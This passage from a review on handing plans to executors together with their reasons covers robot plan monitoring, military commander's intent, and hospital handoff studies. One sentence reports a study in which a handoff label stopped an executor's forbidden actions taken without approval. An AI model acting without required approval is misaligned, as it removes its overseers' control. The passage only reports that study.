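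The same executor would then attempt each task under three conditions. Let a₀ be its success rate with the steps alone, a₁ with the steps and the reason, and a₂ when the plan also names the correct repair. Its failure rate with the steps alone splits into

1 − a₀ = (a₁ − a₀) + (a₂ − a₁) + (1 − a₂).

a₁ − a₀ is the share of runs that succeed because the executor has the reason. a₂ − a₁ is the share that fail because the executor had the reason but did not use it, and 1 − a₂ is the share that fail because it did not carry out a repair it had been told to make. With invented rates of 50%, 75% and 90% for a₀, a₁ and a₂, missing reasons would account for 25 percentage points of failure, unused reasons for 15 and failed execution for 10.

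An executor might fail to use a reason because it overlooked the reason or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Repeating the reason when the train turns out to be full would help to distinguish these two failures, much as Liu and colleagues' reminders did for whole plans. The experiment would also need a condition with irrelevant text of the same length, because a longer prompt can itself change what a model does. Runs in which the train has seats would show whether the reasons distract the executor when nothing goes wrong.

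Such an experiment needs more runs than many of the studies above used. Researchers would need about 385 independent runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same tasks in every condition would reduce this number, but an experiment with 104 or 165 tasks and one run of each could still easily miss a useful effect.

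The studies by Erdogan and colleagues and by Aghzal and colleagues did not include this comparison, nor did the two studies of plan-keeping. Sun and colleagues came closer by varying what the handoff said about a missing approval. The "blocker" label stopped the forbidden actions, but it also told the executor how to treat the missing approval, so the result is closer to a₂ than to a₁. It shows that the executor could obey a clear prohibition, but not whether it could have inferred one from a reason.

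## Plans that carry their reasons in machine-readable form

When the planner is a search program, it has to represent its reasons as data while it works. These reasons are the condition each step brings about, the facts the program assumes, and the rule it uses to rank actions. The program can copy some of this data into the plan. If a copied reason is a true-or-false condition, the executor's software can test it without interpreting a sentence.

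Robotics researchers have worked on plans with machine-readable reasons since the early 1970s. One researcher has also compared executors that have the same repairs available but differ in the reasons they receive, which the language-model studies have not done.

### From triangle tables to stored explanations

STRIPS made plans for a mobile robot called Shakey. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, the program that carried out Shakey's plans. It ran only the parts of a plan that the task still required and could run a part again. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) presents the triangle table, a format for storing such plans. A stored plan has parameters in place of particular rooms and objects, so STRIPS can reuse it, or a part of it, as a single action in a later plan.

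A triangle table has a column for the effects of each step and a row for each later point at which those effects still hold. From it, the executor can read off a *kernel* for every point in the plan, meaning the set of facts that must be true now for the remaining steps to work. The plan for turning off the water in the cellar has these kernels:

| Where to continue | Facts that must hold |
|---|---|
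| Take the key from the hook | key on hook, door locked, water on |
| Unlock the cellar door | key in hand, door locked, water on |
| Close the valve | door unlocked, water on |
| Finished | water off |

After each action, the executor looks for the lowest row whose facts all hold and continues from there. If somebody has already unlocked the cellar, it goes straight to the valve. If the key is back on its hook, it starts again. If the key has fallen down a drain, no row fits and it needs a new plan. More than a decade later, Nilsson (1985) still thought the idea relevant and proposed a robot-programming language based on it in *Triangle Tables*.

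Kambhampati and Hendler (1988), in *Flexible reuse of plans via annotation and verification*, had the planner annotate every plan it produced with reasons so that it could reuse the plan later. A program checks an old plan's annotations against the new problem, finds where the plan no longer applies, and lists changes for the planner to make.

Kambhampati, in *A Theory of Plan Modification* (1990), calls these annotations a *validation structure*, a layered explanation of why the plan is correct. Modifying a plan means removing the inconsistencies that a change has introduced into that explanation. Kambhampati and Hendler, in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (1992), consider changes to the problem, to the expected state of the world and to the plan's own structure. The explanation depends on what the planner believes, so if the planner wrongly believes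 that a bridge can bear a bulldozer, the validation structure will still be consistent.

In 1998, Manuela Veloso, Martha Pollack and Michael Cox monitored the reasons for a planner's choices while it was still planning, because the world can change during that time and may undermine choices already made. According to Cooksey, they did not put all of these reasons into the finished plan or focus on monitoring them while a robot carried it out.

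### Six fields for every action

In a thesis supervised by Veloso, Cooksey proposes a *rationale-driven plan* that gives the executor more of the planner's reasons. Each action has six fields, grouped under three kinds of rationale.

| Kind of rationale | Fields | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | preconditions, effects | What must be true before the action, and what the action changes |
| Processing | why-this-action, relevant-to, joint-with | Why the planner chose this action and its details, which goal it serves, and which other robots take part |
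| Constraint | constraints | Facts that the planner checked or assumed, but that no step is there to bring about |

Without the constraints, a robot running late could break a speed limit to make up time or take a shortcut through an area the planner had ruled out.

Each constraint is a function that returns true or false. For a plan to walk to the shop without an umbrella, the thesis gives an example that amounts to

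SkyClear(*c*, *r*) = (*c* < 50%) ∧ (*r* = 0),

where *c* is the cloud cover and *r* is the amount of rain or other precipitation. When the function returns false, the plan would have to include an umbrella.

The planner fills in the fields at different stages of its search. Suppose it is evaluating a soccer robot's kick to a teammate at 45°. It records that a pass is open in that direction and that the kick is meant for that teammate. It also records the constraint that the robot must not kick towards its own goal, which would rule out a kick at 145° to the goalkeeper.

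When several actions are possible, the planner records the rule it used to choose between them, such as preferring shots to passes and passes to dribbling. Once the plan is complete, it adds the goal each action serves and marks any unneeded effects as superfluous, so the robot won't waste time restoring them.

*Recording Rationale in &lt;I-N-C-A&gt; for Plan Analysis*, by Wickler, Potter and Tate, describes a format that divides a plan into unresolved issues, activities, constraints and annotations. When the planner adds an activity, such as flying a rescue aircraft to a certain place, an annotation links it to the issue it resolved. Reasons for choosing one option over another are the hardest to record usefully. If the planner picked an action at random, the annotation can record only that.

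Wickler and colleagues leave out why the planner preferred one solution to another, except when the choice was forced or a user made it. A search program may reject an option only after trying many continuations that each fail for a different reason, and those failures are hard to reduce to a meaningful explanation. Such a planner could record that the user forbade the inland route, but might have no short explanation of why its search abandoned the surface streets.

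### Marking what has to stay true

A classical planner assumes that only the plan's actions change the world. If a robot picks up a key, the planner assumes the robot will still be holding it when it reaches the locked door. Cooksey makes this assumption explicit by working through the finished plan from the last action to the first.

Let the actions be *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, and let Cₙ be the empty set. For each action *a*ⱼ, starting from the last, the program computes

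constraints(*a*ⱼ) = Cⱼ \ Eff(*a*ⱼ),

Cⱼ₋₁ = constraints(*a*ⱼ) ∪ Pre(*a*ⱼ).

The program works backward through the plan. At each action, it takes the conditions that later actions need and removes those that the current action will bring about. The rest must already be true and stay true, so they become constraints on the current action. The program then adds the action's own preconditions to them and moves to the previous action. It also deletes effects that neither a later action nor the goal needs.

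Suppose the plan is to pick up a key, move twice and unlock a door. The robot must be holding the key to unlock the door, so both moves receive the constraint "holding the key". The constraint goes back no further than the pickup, which is the step that satisfies it. A move's own preconditions are only that the robot is in one room and that an open room adjoins it, so without the added constraint, a robot that had dropped the key would not detect the problem until it had to unlock the door.

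These constraints are the conditions that a plan's causal links would protect at each step. The kernels of a triangle table contain them too, so an executor that used kernels would also look for the key after every move. Here the backward pass recovers something that Shakey's designers already had. The thesis differs more in what the robot can do when a condition fails, because it pairs the record with a choice of repairs.

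As printed, the pass also omits conditions that a kernel would contain, because it starts from an empty set instead of from the goals. A robot that had delivered one key and gone to fetch another would therefore have no constraint making it check that the first was still in place. This does no harm in the key experiments, where only the robot moves the keys, but in a building with people, somebody might well take the delivered key away.

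### Finding the failed reason and choosing a repair

The robot in Cooksey's scheme does not invent repairs. It has a collection of prepared ones, each listing the reasons it can restore and the constraints it respects. The robot then works through a loop:

1. It collects the current action's constraints and reasons for choice that are no longer true, together with any false preconditions if the action has not yet run, or missing effects if it has.
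2. It puts the failed reasons in order.
3. For each one, it selects the repairs that can restore it without breaking the action's constraints, and ranks them.
4. It tries the repairs in turn until the reason is true again.

Calling the planner for a new plan counts as a repair for every possible reason, so the robot always has something left to try.

In an example from robot soccer, two defenders stand on either side of a gap that they can close if an opponent shoots. One has drifted into the zone in front of its own goal, where touching the ball would incur a penalty. It is now out of position, in a forbidden zone, and no longer blocking shots with its partner. It has to leave the zone first, because if it headed straight for its proper position, it might take a path that stays inside the zone.

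The other defender is standing where the plan put it, so checking its own preconditions and effects reveals no problem. But it was put there to block shots jointly with its partner, and that reason no longer holds. If the plan records the reason, the robot can move across to cover the direct shot alone until its partner returns; otherwise it would stay in place and guard only half the gap.

The loop never tests the field that names the goal an action serves. A robot whose task had become pointless, like Tambe's scout when it no longer had a company to scout for, would therefore carry on unless a designer had also written the task's purpose as a constraint. The thesis also assumes that no repair will undo an earlier one. The loop doesn't check this, so designers have to ensure it themselves.

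### The cost of a dropped key

Imagine six rooms in a row. A robot picks up a key in room 1 and has to unlock a door in room 6. As the robot leaves room 2, the key slips from its gripper and stays in that room.

If the plan lists holding the key as a condition of every move, the robot discovers the loss in room 3. It goes back one room, picks up the key and returns, which takes three extra actions. If the plan lists holding the key only as a precondition for unlocking, the robot discovers the loss in room 6. It then needs nine extra actions: four moves back, one to pick up the key and four moves forward. If it also has to call the planner, and a call counts as ten actions, the total is 19.

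A robot that has gone *d* rooms past the key needs 2*d* + 1 extra actions, plus whatever any call adds. If it drops the key once and is equally likely to do so on each of the five moves, it needs seven extra actions on average when it notices at the door, compared with three when it notices immediately.

Discovering a problem late can also rule out a repair that takes little computation. In Cooksey's experiments, the prepared repair for a lost key tries to move the robot directly to the room where the key is, which works only if that room adjoins the one the robot is in. A robot in room 3 could use this repair, but one in room 6 would have to call the planner.

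### Ten problems in a grid of rooms

Cooksey tested this in a simulated grid of 25 rooms, some locked. The robot had to deliver one or two keys to particular rooms, and might need other keys to get there. A standard search program made the plans, and three versions of the robot carried them out.

| Version | Reasons in the plan | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Central planner | Preconditions and effects | Calls the planner |
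| Local repair | Preconditions and effects | Tries the prepared repairs, then calls the planner |
| Rationale-driven | The same, without superfluous effects but with conditions that must persist | Tries the same repairs, then calls the planner |

In the first experiment, every action cost 1 and every call to the planner cost 10. During each action, the robot had a 30% chance of failing to move and a 30% chance of dropping a key it was holding. Across ten problems, each run 100 times, the rationale-driven robot had the lowest average costs and rarely called the planner. The robot that called the planner after every failure had the highest average costs.

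The most informative comparison is between the two robots that made local repairs, since they could make the same repairs and differed only in the information in their plans. The extra conditions, which are only one kind of reason, saved a good deal of effort, although removing the superfluous effects may also have contributed.

The size of the saving depends on the failure rate, which was very high. At a 30% failure rate per action, a robot has only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of carrying a key through five moves without dropping it. At 1%, the chance would be 95%, and most runs would not need the extra conditions.

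A second experiment varied the penalty for each call from 0 to 20 on one of the ten problems. The rationale-driven robot did best throughout, even when calls carried no penalty. In that case, the other robot that made local repairs did worst, because it sometimes wasted actions trying to get back to a distant key before it gave up and called. Above a penalty of about 4, the robot that always called fell clearly behind.

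The experiment shows the value of noticing problems early more clearly than the value of repairing plans locally. The robot that always called the planner had only preconditions and effects, so it too discovered a lost key late. This is a simpler explanation for the result with free calls than that a robot can repair a plan better than its planner can. Cooksey did not include a fourth version that called the planner as soon as a persistent condition failed. With free calls, it might have done at least as well as the rationale-driven robot.

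The third experiment returned to all ten problems, with no penalty for calls, but now a key had a 60% chance of landing in the wrong place, with near and far misses equally likely. The rationale-driven robot did best on almost every problem, but its task was easier. Under its plan, a key near the right place was good enough, while the other robots had to place it exactly.

By a rough calculation, accepting near misses would by itself save about four actions per delivery, before counting any other failures. A robot that accepts them succeeds in 70% of attempts to put down a key, so it needs about 1.4 attempts on average, while the other robots succeed in 40% and need 2.5. Each further attempt takes at least four actions: going to the key, picking it up, coming back and putting it down.

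Cooksey acknowledges that this slightly disadvantaged the robot relying on the planner. The planner could have used the looser goal, but that would have tripled the number of places it had to consider. A reason such as "near is good enough" can help an executor, but this experiment cannot separate its benefit from that of the persistent conditions.

### Passing a soccer ball

The soccer experiments in the thesis compare different repairs, not plans with and without reasons. In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pass to a teammate while one opponent guarded the ball and another guarded the teammate. The reasons behind the pass were that the robot had the ball and that the pass was open. Cooksey ran the test from one fixed starting formation and again from random positions.

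| What the robot with the ball does | Success from the fixed start | Success from random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Kicks as soon as it faces the target | 2.4% | 21.3% |
| Dribbles if it has to, and accepts any chance of a pass | 31% | Not tested |
| Dribbles until the estimated chance of a successful pass exceeds 15% | 37% | 47.7% |
| Does the same, and moves the teammate's zone closer | 60.6% | 46.7% |

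Dribbling mainly protects possession. Moving the teammate's zone deals with the other failed reason, that the pass is not open, by changing another robot's part of the plan. This added more than 20 percentage points from the fixed start but nothing from random starts, perhaps because the second opponent was then less often in the way. The robot can use the reason "the pass is not open" to identify what to restore, but not to determine which repair will work from its present position.

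Cooksey therefore trained a neural network to predict whether the dribbling repair would lead to a successful pass. It was right 65% to 71% of the time, but a good part of this accuracy was easy to achieve because most passes failed. In the test set with 71% accuracy, only half of the network's predictions of success were correct, so always predicting failure would have been just as accurate.

The Carnegie Mellon team used an earlier version of the method in the semi-final and final of a 2015 RoboCup league for small robots, adding two kinds of dribbling for use under pressure from an opponent. Passes under pressure succeeded in 7 of 33 attempts when the robot lined up and kicked, in 15 of 29 when it turned with the ball first, and in 13 of 20 when it first carried the ball elsewhere. The robots dribbled only in the attacking half and used different moves in different situations, so these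 figures don't compare the moves fairly, but they do show that the method worked against unfamiliar opponents.

### Meeting at sea

The experiments with underwater vehicles better illustrate how a reason can change what counts as a failure. Two simulated vehicles criss-cross the boundary between river water and seawater. On each leg they dive and climb repeatedly, one near the surface while the other is deep, then come up at the same place and synchronise over wifi before setting off again. They have no GPS underwater, so currents carry them off course.

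The plan gives exact coordinates for every meeting, but the only reason attached to them is that the vehicles must be able to connect. The coordinates serve mainly to send the vehicles in the right direction, so a vehicle that surfaces in the wrong place may still be able to connect. It can try the wifi first, which takes three seconds, and travel to the coordinates only if its partner is out of range.

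Cooksey ran each repair 5,000 times in each of several conditions, with a wifi range of 100 metres and ten minutes counted for each satellite call to the planner. In a moderate current that pushed both vehicles the same way, trying the wifi first was reliably faster than travelling to the coordinates first. In another current, trying the wifi first helped less often, but the attempt took only seconds. Both methods were much faster than calling the planner after every failure.

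When waves made wifi impossible, the best choice was to travel to the coordinates and call the planner from there. Vehicles that called from where they surfaced did worst, because they had to call again when they reached the coordinates and still could not connect.

A call also delays the partner. Suppose one vehicle surfaces at the coordinates and the other two minutes away, and both rely on the satellite. The vehicle at the coordinates waits five minutes for a wifi signal, then spends ten minutes on a call, so they reunite after 15 minutes. If both surface off target, three and four minutes away, each detects the problem at once. They call without waiting, travel to the coordinates and meet after 14 minutes. A vehicle that surfaces on target can thus lose more time than one that detects its own error, because it cannot detect its partner's.

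No single ranking of the repairs suited every kind of water. For a route through several kinds, Cooksey trained networks to predict the cost of each repair from the vehicle's current position and its destination. The vehicles finished about ten minutes sooner than with the best fixed ranking because they no longer waited five minutes for wifi at each of the last two meeting places, where it never worked.

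### What the designers still have to supply

In all these experiments, people decided in advance which reasons the plan would contain. The planner's developers wrote the reasons it could record while searching, and in the ocean missions human operators wrote the whole plan, including the reasons. An obstacle goes unnoticed if it makes none of the recorded conditions false. If the shop had closed, for example, the function for a clear sky would still send the walker there on a fine day.

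A recorded condition can also be a proxy, like "Friday" in the bulldozer plan. A walker with a waterproof coat could ignore the clouds, but the function contains nothing about staying dry, so a program that tests it would still mark the plan invalid. Making a reason testable may mean keeping only the test and losing the explanation, which the executor needs to recognize when the test no longer matters.

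People also wrote the repairs, separately for each setting. The robot that moved its teammate's zone did better because Cooksey saw that the existing repairs didn't handle a guarded receiver, and wrote one that did. When a reason fails and no prepared repair covers it, the robot can only call the planner. The thesis suggests generating repairs automatically, but warns that this could turn into planning for every possible failure, which local repairs were supposed to avoid.

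Rejected alternatives are missing too. In Cooksey's example, a planner assumes a door is closed and sends the robot the long way round. The robot passes the door and sees that it is open, but continues on the longer route because nothing in its plan has failed. A record of why the planner rejected the door would let the robot take the shorter route or report that the door is open. The thesis leaves such records to future work, where they would face the problem that Wickler and colleagues describe.

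### Where the planner got its information

In *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) also record the source of each fact, a kind of reason that Cooksey's fields do not explicitly provide for. They extended SHOP3, a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches actions an agent can perform. As it plans, the extended version records causal links, the part of its model that each choice came from, and the information sources it used to check preconditions. A second program turns these records into a graph in PROV, a web standard for describing where information comes from.

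In their demonstration, the goal is to get a high-resolution image of a place. Either an aircraft or a ground rover can achieve it, and the plan draws on an elevation map and a terrain map. A reviewer can state how much to trust each source, for instance 0.80 for the elevation map and 0.20 for the terrain map, and the program carries these values through the graph. A step that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their values, while a goal that can be reached in several ways gets the highest. The terrain map therefore lowers confidence in the rover's part of the plan, but the goal keeps the higher value of the aircraft's part.

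The program can also work out what would happen if a source turned out to be wrong. For each goal or step *m*, it computes E(*m*), a collection of sets of assumptions, each of which is enough to support *m*. If a reviewer rejects the sources or agents in a set N, the support that remains is

E(*m*)/N = {S ∈ E(*m*) : N ∩ S = ∅}.

If nothing remains, at least one member of N was necessary. Suppose, to simplify the demonstration, that the aircraft needs the elevation map and the rover needs both maps. Then

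E(goal) = {{aircraft, elevation map}, {rover, elevation map, terrain map}}.

The plan can still succeed if the terrain map is rejected, because the first set remains. But the goal depends on the elevation map, because rejecting that map rules out both sets.

Friedman and colleagues used the graph after planning had finished, to help a person review the plan before relying on it. They name replanning and contingency planning as future uses. In related work on plan repair, they already use the causal links to find the smallest part of a plan that a failure has compromised, so the planner can leave the rest alone. If the sources were recorded too, a planner that learned the terrain map was out of date could replan only the rover's route before the rover got stuck on it.

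## Orders and handovers that state their purpose

Cooksey's robots could use a reason only if it was a condition that software could test. People can also act on a reason written as an ordinary sentence. In several armies, a commander states what a unit has to achieve and why, and the unit's leader works out how. Hospitals have a related practice for the clinical handover, in which a doctor going off shift passes patients to the next doctor.

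### From Auftragstaktik to commander's intent

The German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-oriented command, dates from the early nineteenth century. Napoleon had defeated armies that relied on rigid formations and blind obedience, and the Germans responded by giving junior officers more freedom to act. J. L. Silva, who described the practice for American infantry officers in 1989, calls it a social norm, not a set of procedures. The army expected subordinates to act decisively when a battle became confused, and accepted less control over them. Superiors knew their subordinates well enough to judge how much to leave to each one, and supported those who acted in good faith.

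US Army doctrine has included the idea of conveying a commander's intentions since 1905, but the term *commander's intent* entered its main operations manual only in 1982. Decision-making had become more centralised in the 1970s, and events such as the failed rescue of American hostages in Iran suggested that commanders on the scene needed more authority. The manual's 1993 edition defines commander's intent as a concise statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. Units two levels down must understand the statement, which should guide them even when the plan no longer applies. This definition does not mention the trust and personal knowledge that Silva considered essential.

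Colonel Bernd Horn of the Canadian Forces, in a chapter of *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), explains that in such an order the commander decides what effect the subordinate must achieve, why it is needed, what resources are available and how much risk is acceptable. The commander also sets the few limits that are necessary, and the subordinate chooses the method. This gives an executor much of what they need for a safe repair. The executor can tell from the purpose what the repair must restore, and from the limits and acceptable risk which constraints apply and how far their authority extends.

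Horn warns that the approach does not suit every situation. Inexperienced subordinates may not know enough to choose a method, and some crises leave so little time that a direct command is better.

### The same order with and without its purpose

Suppose a company receives the order "Take that hill" and finds a minefield across the only approach. It can spend hours clearing the mines, or it can report the obstacle and wait. If the order is "Take that hill, to provide cover for the unit below", the company can also look for another position that would let it cover the unit.

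The second order comes from an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point by Angus Fletcher, who studies how people plan through stories, and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines. They describe two other changes that the company could handle if it knew the purpose. If another hill offers better cover, the company can go there instead. If the unit below has moved on, the company doesn't need to take any hill, even though the way up is clear.

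Fletcher and Gaines recommend dividing the commander's plan into smaller orders of the same form. For example, one team fires on a hill so that other teams can capture it, and a soldier in that team keeps the machine guns supplied with ammunition so that the gunners can keep firing. Each reason is in effect a causal link between a task and the later action that depends on it. The soldier's order includes the reason for supplying the guns, but not the reason for capturing the hill. The US rule that units two levels down must understand the commander's intent partly solves this problem.

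They also warn against orders such as "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers". A leader who discovers the minefield cannot satisfy both halves and has to guess which matters more. They want the commander to rank the two, for instance by ordering the company to take the hill with as little loss of life as possible. They say they have tested their training method in scientific trials with special forces, conventional troops and civilians, but the article gives no results.

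A unit can know the purpose of its orders without knowing what its neighbours are doing. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his commanders a destination, a line of advance and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and told them not to ask for more men or vehicles during the fighting. At one point, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the heavy emphasis on improvisation and the lack of strong control. In the minefield example, the company might likewise move to a second hill that friendly artillery is about to shell.

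### Why the purpose needs its own place

When a task becomes impossible, the subordinate has to know which parts of the order still apply. This is easier if the commander has stated the purpose separately instead of scattering the reasons among the tasks, provided that the statement doesn't repeat the tasks.

Many statements do repeat them. Gary Klein, a decision-making researcher, collected 97 intent statements of 21 to 484 words. In one long statement, a brigade commander at the US Army's National Training Center began with the purpose, which was to protect the corps's rear and the build-up of further forces. Most of the rest described where each battalion would go and what it would do there. If all of that counts as intent, a battalion that can't reach its assigned hill has failed the intent as well as the task.

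Later, a battalion commander asked the same brigade commander to clarify his battalion's mission. The brigade commander replied, with some irritation, that if the battalion didn't get its task right, a particular task force could not get through. This reason is much more useful because, if the battalion's method fails, its commander knows that any substitute has to let the task force pass.

Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports the same problem two levels down. Observers at a US Army training centre often saw company commanders issue lengthy guidance as their intent, which made it hard to distinguish from the concept of the operation. Dotterer blames this for units failing to accomplish their missions adequately, but observations from exercises cannot show whether shorter statements would have improved the results.

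### Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes an experiment on whether subordinates can use an intent statement when events depart from the plan. A fuller scholarly account, *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000), describes how remote supervisors in armies, air traffic control and nuclear power plants send plans to people on the spot, who must adapt them when local conditions differ from what the planners expected.

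Four active-duty US battalions took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander acted as planner, with four company commanders as executors. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write a complete battalion order, including an intent statement. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was practice in writing orders.

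An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could not complete their mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the second, they had completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Both reports fitted the battalion's intent statement. Every intent statement contained enough information to help the company commanders respond.

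Each battalion commander told the investigator what he expected the company commanders to do. The company commanders then gave their responses, and the battalion commander judged whether they matched his intent. With four battalions, four companies in each and two reports, there were 32 episodes.

| Result | Episodes | Share of all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted the response | 17 | 53% |
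| Accepted, but the company commander had misread the situation and matched by accident | 3 | 9% |
| Accepted, but the response differed substantially from the one expected | 3 | 9% |
| Matches that remain | 11 | 34% |

There is a case for counting the three responses in the third row as matches. The battalion commanders accepted them because the company commanders were "thinking along the right lines", and the point of stating an intent is to let subordinates choose different methods. The experiment measured agreement with the superior, not whether a response would have worked, so it may have counted some good responses as failures. But even with those three included, almost half of the responses failed to match.

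### What the company commanders did

The company commanders whose responses matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures in the battalion order. They also recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

The others generally did not refer to the intent statement, and Shattuck also found several other problems. One commander chose to move his company without enough time, and the enemy would have attacked it from the side. A few would not act until they had more information. Some had information about enemy units but did not take it into account. Others kept to their assigned mission after a major event nearby had put the larger objective at risk, much like the inflexible rule-followers Dekker describes. Battalion and company commanders sometimes used the same doctrinal term, such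 as "delay", with different meanings.

A stated reason helps an executor only if they consult it, understand it as the planner meant it, and work out what it requires in the new situation. A commander who never looks at the intent statement fails at the first step. One who defines "delay" differently from the planner may read the statement carefully and still misunderstand it. The commander who tried to move his company might have understood the purpose perfectly, since his mistake was about how long the move would take.

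Officers also get little practice in applying a purpose to a changed situation. Shattuck notes that military schools taught students to write intent statements but gave them virtually no opportunity to practise interpreting one. Officers need the statement only when the battle departs from the plan, so they have to apply it to a situation its author did not have in mind.

The experiment is too small to give a precise success rate. A 95% confidence interval around 34% would run from about 20% to 52% if the 32 episodes were independent. But each company commander responded twice, and four commanders shared each superior, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. However, with only 16 commanders, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit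 from longer service.

More importantly, every battalion order included an intent statement. In the terms of the train-booking test described earlier, the experiment measured a₁, the success rate with the steps and the reason, but not a₀, the rate with the steps alone. We therefore can't tell how much the statements helped, if at all. We also can't conclude that consulting the statement caused the better responses, since more capable officers may have been more likely to consult it.

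### The backbrief

In a *backbrief*, a subordinate explains to the superior how they plan to carry out an order and what it is meant to achieve. This partly solves the problem of one-way communication, because the superior learns what the subordinate has understood and can correct misunderstandings or add information before the operation starts.

All the company commanders in Shattuck's experiment had briefed their orders back before they saw the situation reports, yet only 11 of the 32 responses were sound matches. The experiment had no group that skipped the briefings, so we can't tell whether they helped, but they clearly didn't guarantee a shared understanding. A likely reason is that both sides were discussing the battle they expected. They could agree on every step of the plan and still disagree about what to do if it failed. If a company commander promises to "delay" the enemy, the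 battalion commander will probably assume they both mean the same thing by the word and find nothing to correct.

Shattuck proposes training that tests understanding more directly. The unit's second-in-command writes three to five reports in which the mission is blocked or succeeds unexpectedly, but the intent remains valid. The commander reasons aloud on camera about what each subordinate should do, and each subordinate reasons on camera about the same reports. They then watch the recordings together and look for differences in their reasoning, even where they reached the same decision. This could expose accidental matches like the three in the experiment.

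All four battalion commanders in the experiment found it worthwhile and felt they had learned a great deal. Shattuck expects the training to improve performance dramatically, but he does not report testing units before and after it. He also advises commanders to explain what to do, why, and how they reached the decision. Explaining the reasoning would pass on some of the rejected alternatives, which a short intent statement usually omits.

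A *readback* is a simpler check, standard in aviation and nuclear power, in which the receiver repeats the essential parts of a message. It works well for catching misheard numbers or names, but someone can repeat "Take that hill, to provide cover for the unit below" perfectly without realising that another hill would do. A superior could test whether they understand this by asking, "What will you do if you can't get up the hill?"

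### I-PASS and the hospital handover

Hospitals have produced much larger studies of structured handoffs than armies have. I-PASS is a format for handing over patients, and its letters stand for five parts:

- illness severity, such as whether the patient is stable;
- patient summary, including the events that led to admission, the course of treatment and the present plans;
- action list, or what the next doctor has to do;
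- situation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what might go wrong and how to respond;
- synthesis by the receiver, who summarises the information and can ask questions.

The action list resembles the written plans discussed so far, and the patient summary can supply some of the reasons for it. But I-PASS does not require a separate reason for each action, and its contingency plans are instructions for foreseen problems. Suppose the action list includes a potassium check at ten o'clock, with a contingency plan for a low result, but the laboratory rejects the blood sample. If the night doctor also learned at handover that the patient has an irregular heartbeat and has just started a drug that can lower potassium, they will know to take another sample at once instead of leaving it until morning.

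*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), by Amy Starmer and colleagues, reports the main study of I-PASS, which took place in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada that train paediatricians. The researchers measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then measured errors again for six months at the same time of year as the first period. They reviewed 10,740 admissions in total.

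At each hospital, a nurse reviewed medical records and orders five days a week and collected reports from staff. Two doctors decided whether each incident was an error and whether it had harmed the patient, without knowing if it had happened before or after the change. They agreed on about 70% of incidents and settled the rest by discussion.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
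| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable adverse events (harm caused by an error) | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Adverse events that were not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

Preventable adverse events fell by about one for every 70 admissions. Spoken handovers still took roughly two and a half minutes per patient. The last row supports the researchers' explanation, because better communication should not prevent harm that no error caused. If the patients had been less ill in the second period, the rate of such harm would probably have fallen too.

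Written and spoken handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though chance could explain the increase. Medication errors, which made up about half of the total at the start, hardly changed. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to none, which seems too complete a change for better handovers alone to explain.

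The study also had no comparison group of hospitals that kept their old handovers over the same period, so other safety work may have contributed. The nurses who looked for errors knew when the hospital had introduced I-PASS, though the doctors who classified the errors did not.

### Later studies of I-PASS

In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including community hospitals and adult wards. External mentors coached each hospital. The share of observed spoken handovers that usually included high-quality contingency plans rose from 29% to 78%. The share in which the receiver gave a very good or excellent synthesis rose from 31% to 83%.

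The doctors in training also reported about 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handovers. Major cases fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. These figures are weaker evidence than those from 2014 because they rely on doctors' own reports about a programme they knew they were in, and only 59% answered the survey. Several of the researchers also hold shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. They point out that they designed the study before the company existed and that statisticians not involved in the company analysed the data.

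A randomised trial in six children's intensive-care units in Argentina gave a less encouraging result. The units started with their usual handovers and switched to a Spanish version of I-PASS at different times, in random order. Staff followed the format much more closely after the switch, but the rate of preventable adverse events was 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both before and after. The confidence interval ran from a 26% decrease to a 34% increase, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit. Intensive-care units already tend to check details carefully, which may leave less for a new format to improve.

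In a similar trial in eight adult intensive-care units, clinicians said a poor handover had left them badly prepared for their shift after 7.2% of handovers, down from 10.2%. The length of patients' stays and their time on ventilators did not change. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers and found that eight of nine elements were still much better after 18 months, but that readmissions and urinary infections had not changed significantly.

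Many hospitals measure only whether staff follow the format. An audit in Sudan, *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, found that just 21.6% of handovers initially included the severity of the illness, and reported large improvements after workshops and role-play. These results show that doctors in very different hospitals can learn the format, but not that the next doctor makes better decisions.

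### Which part of the bundle worked

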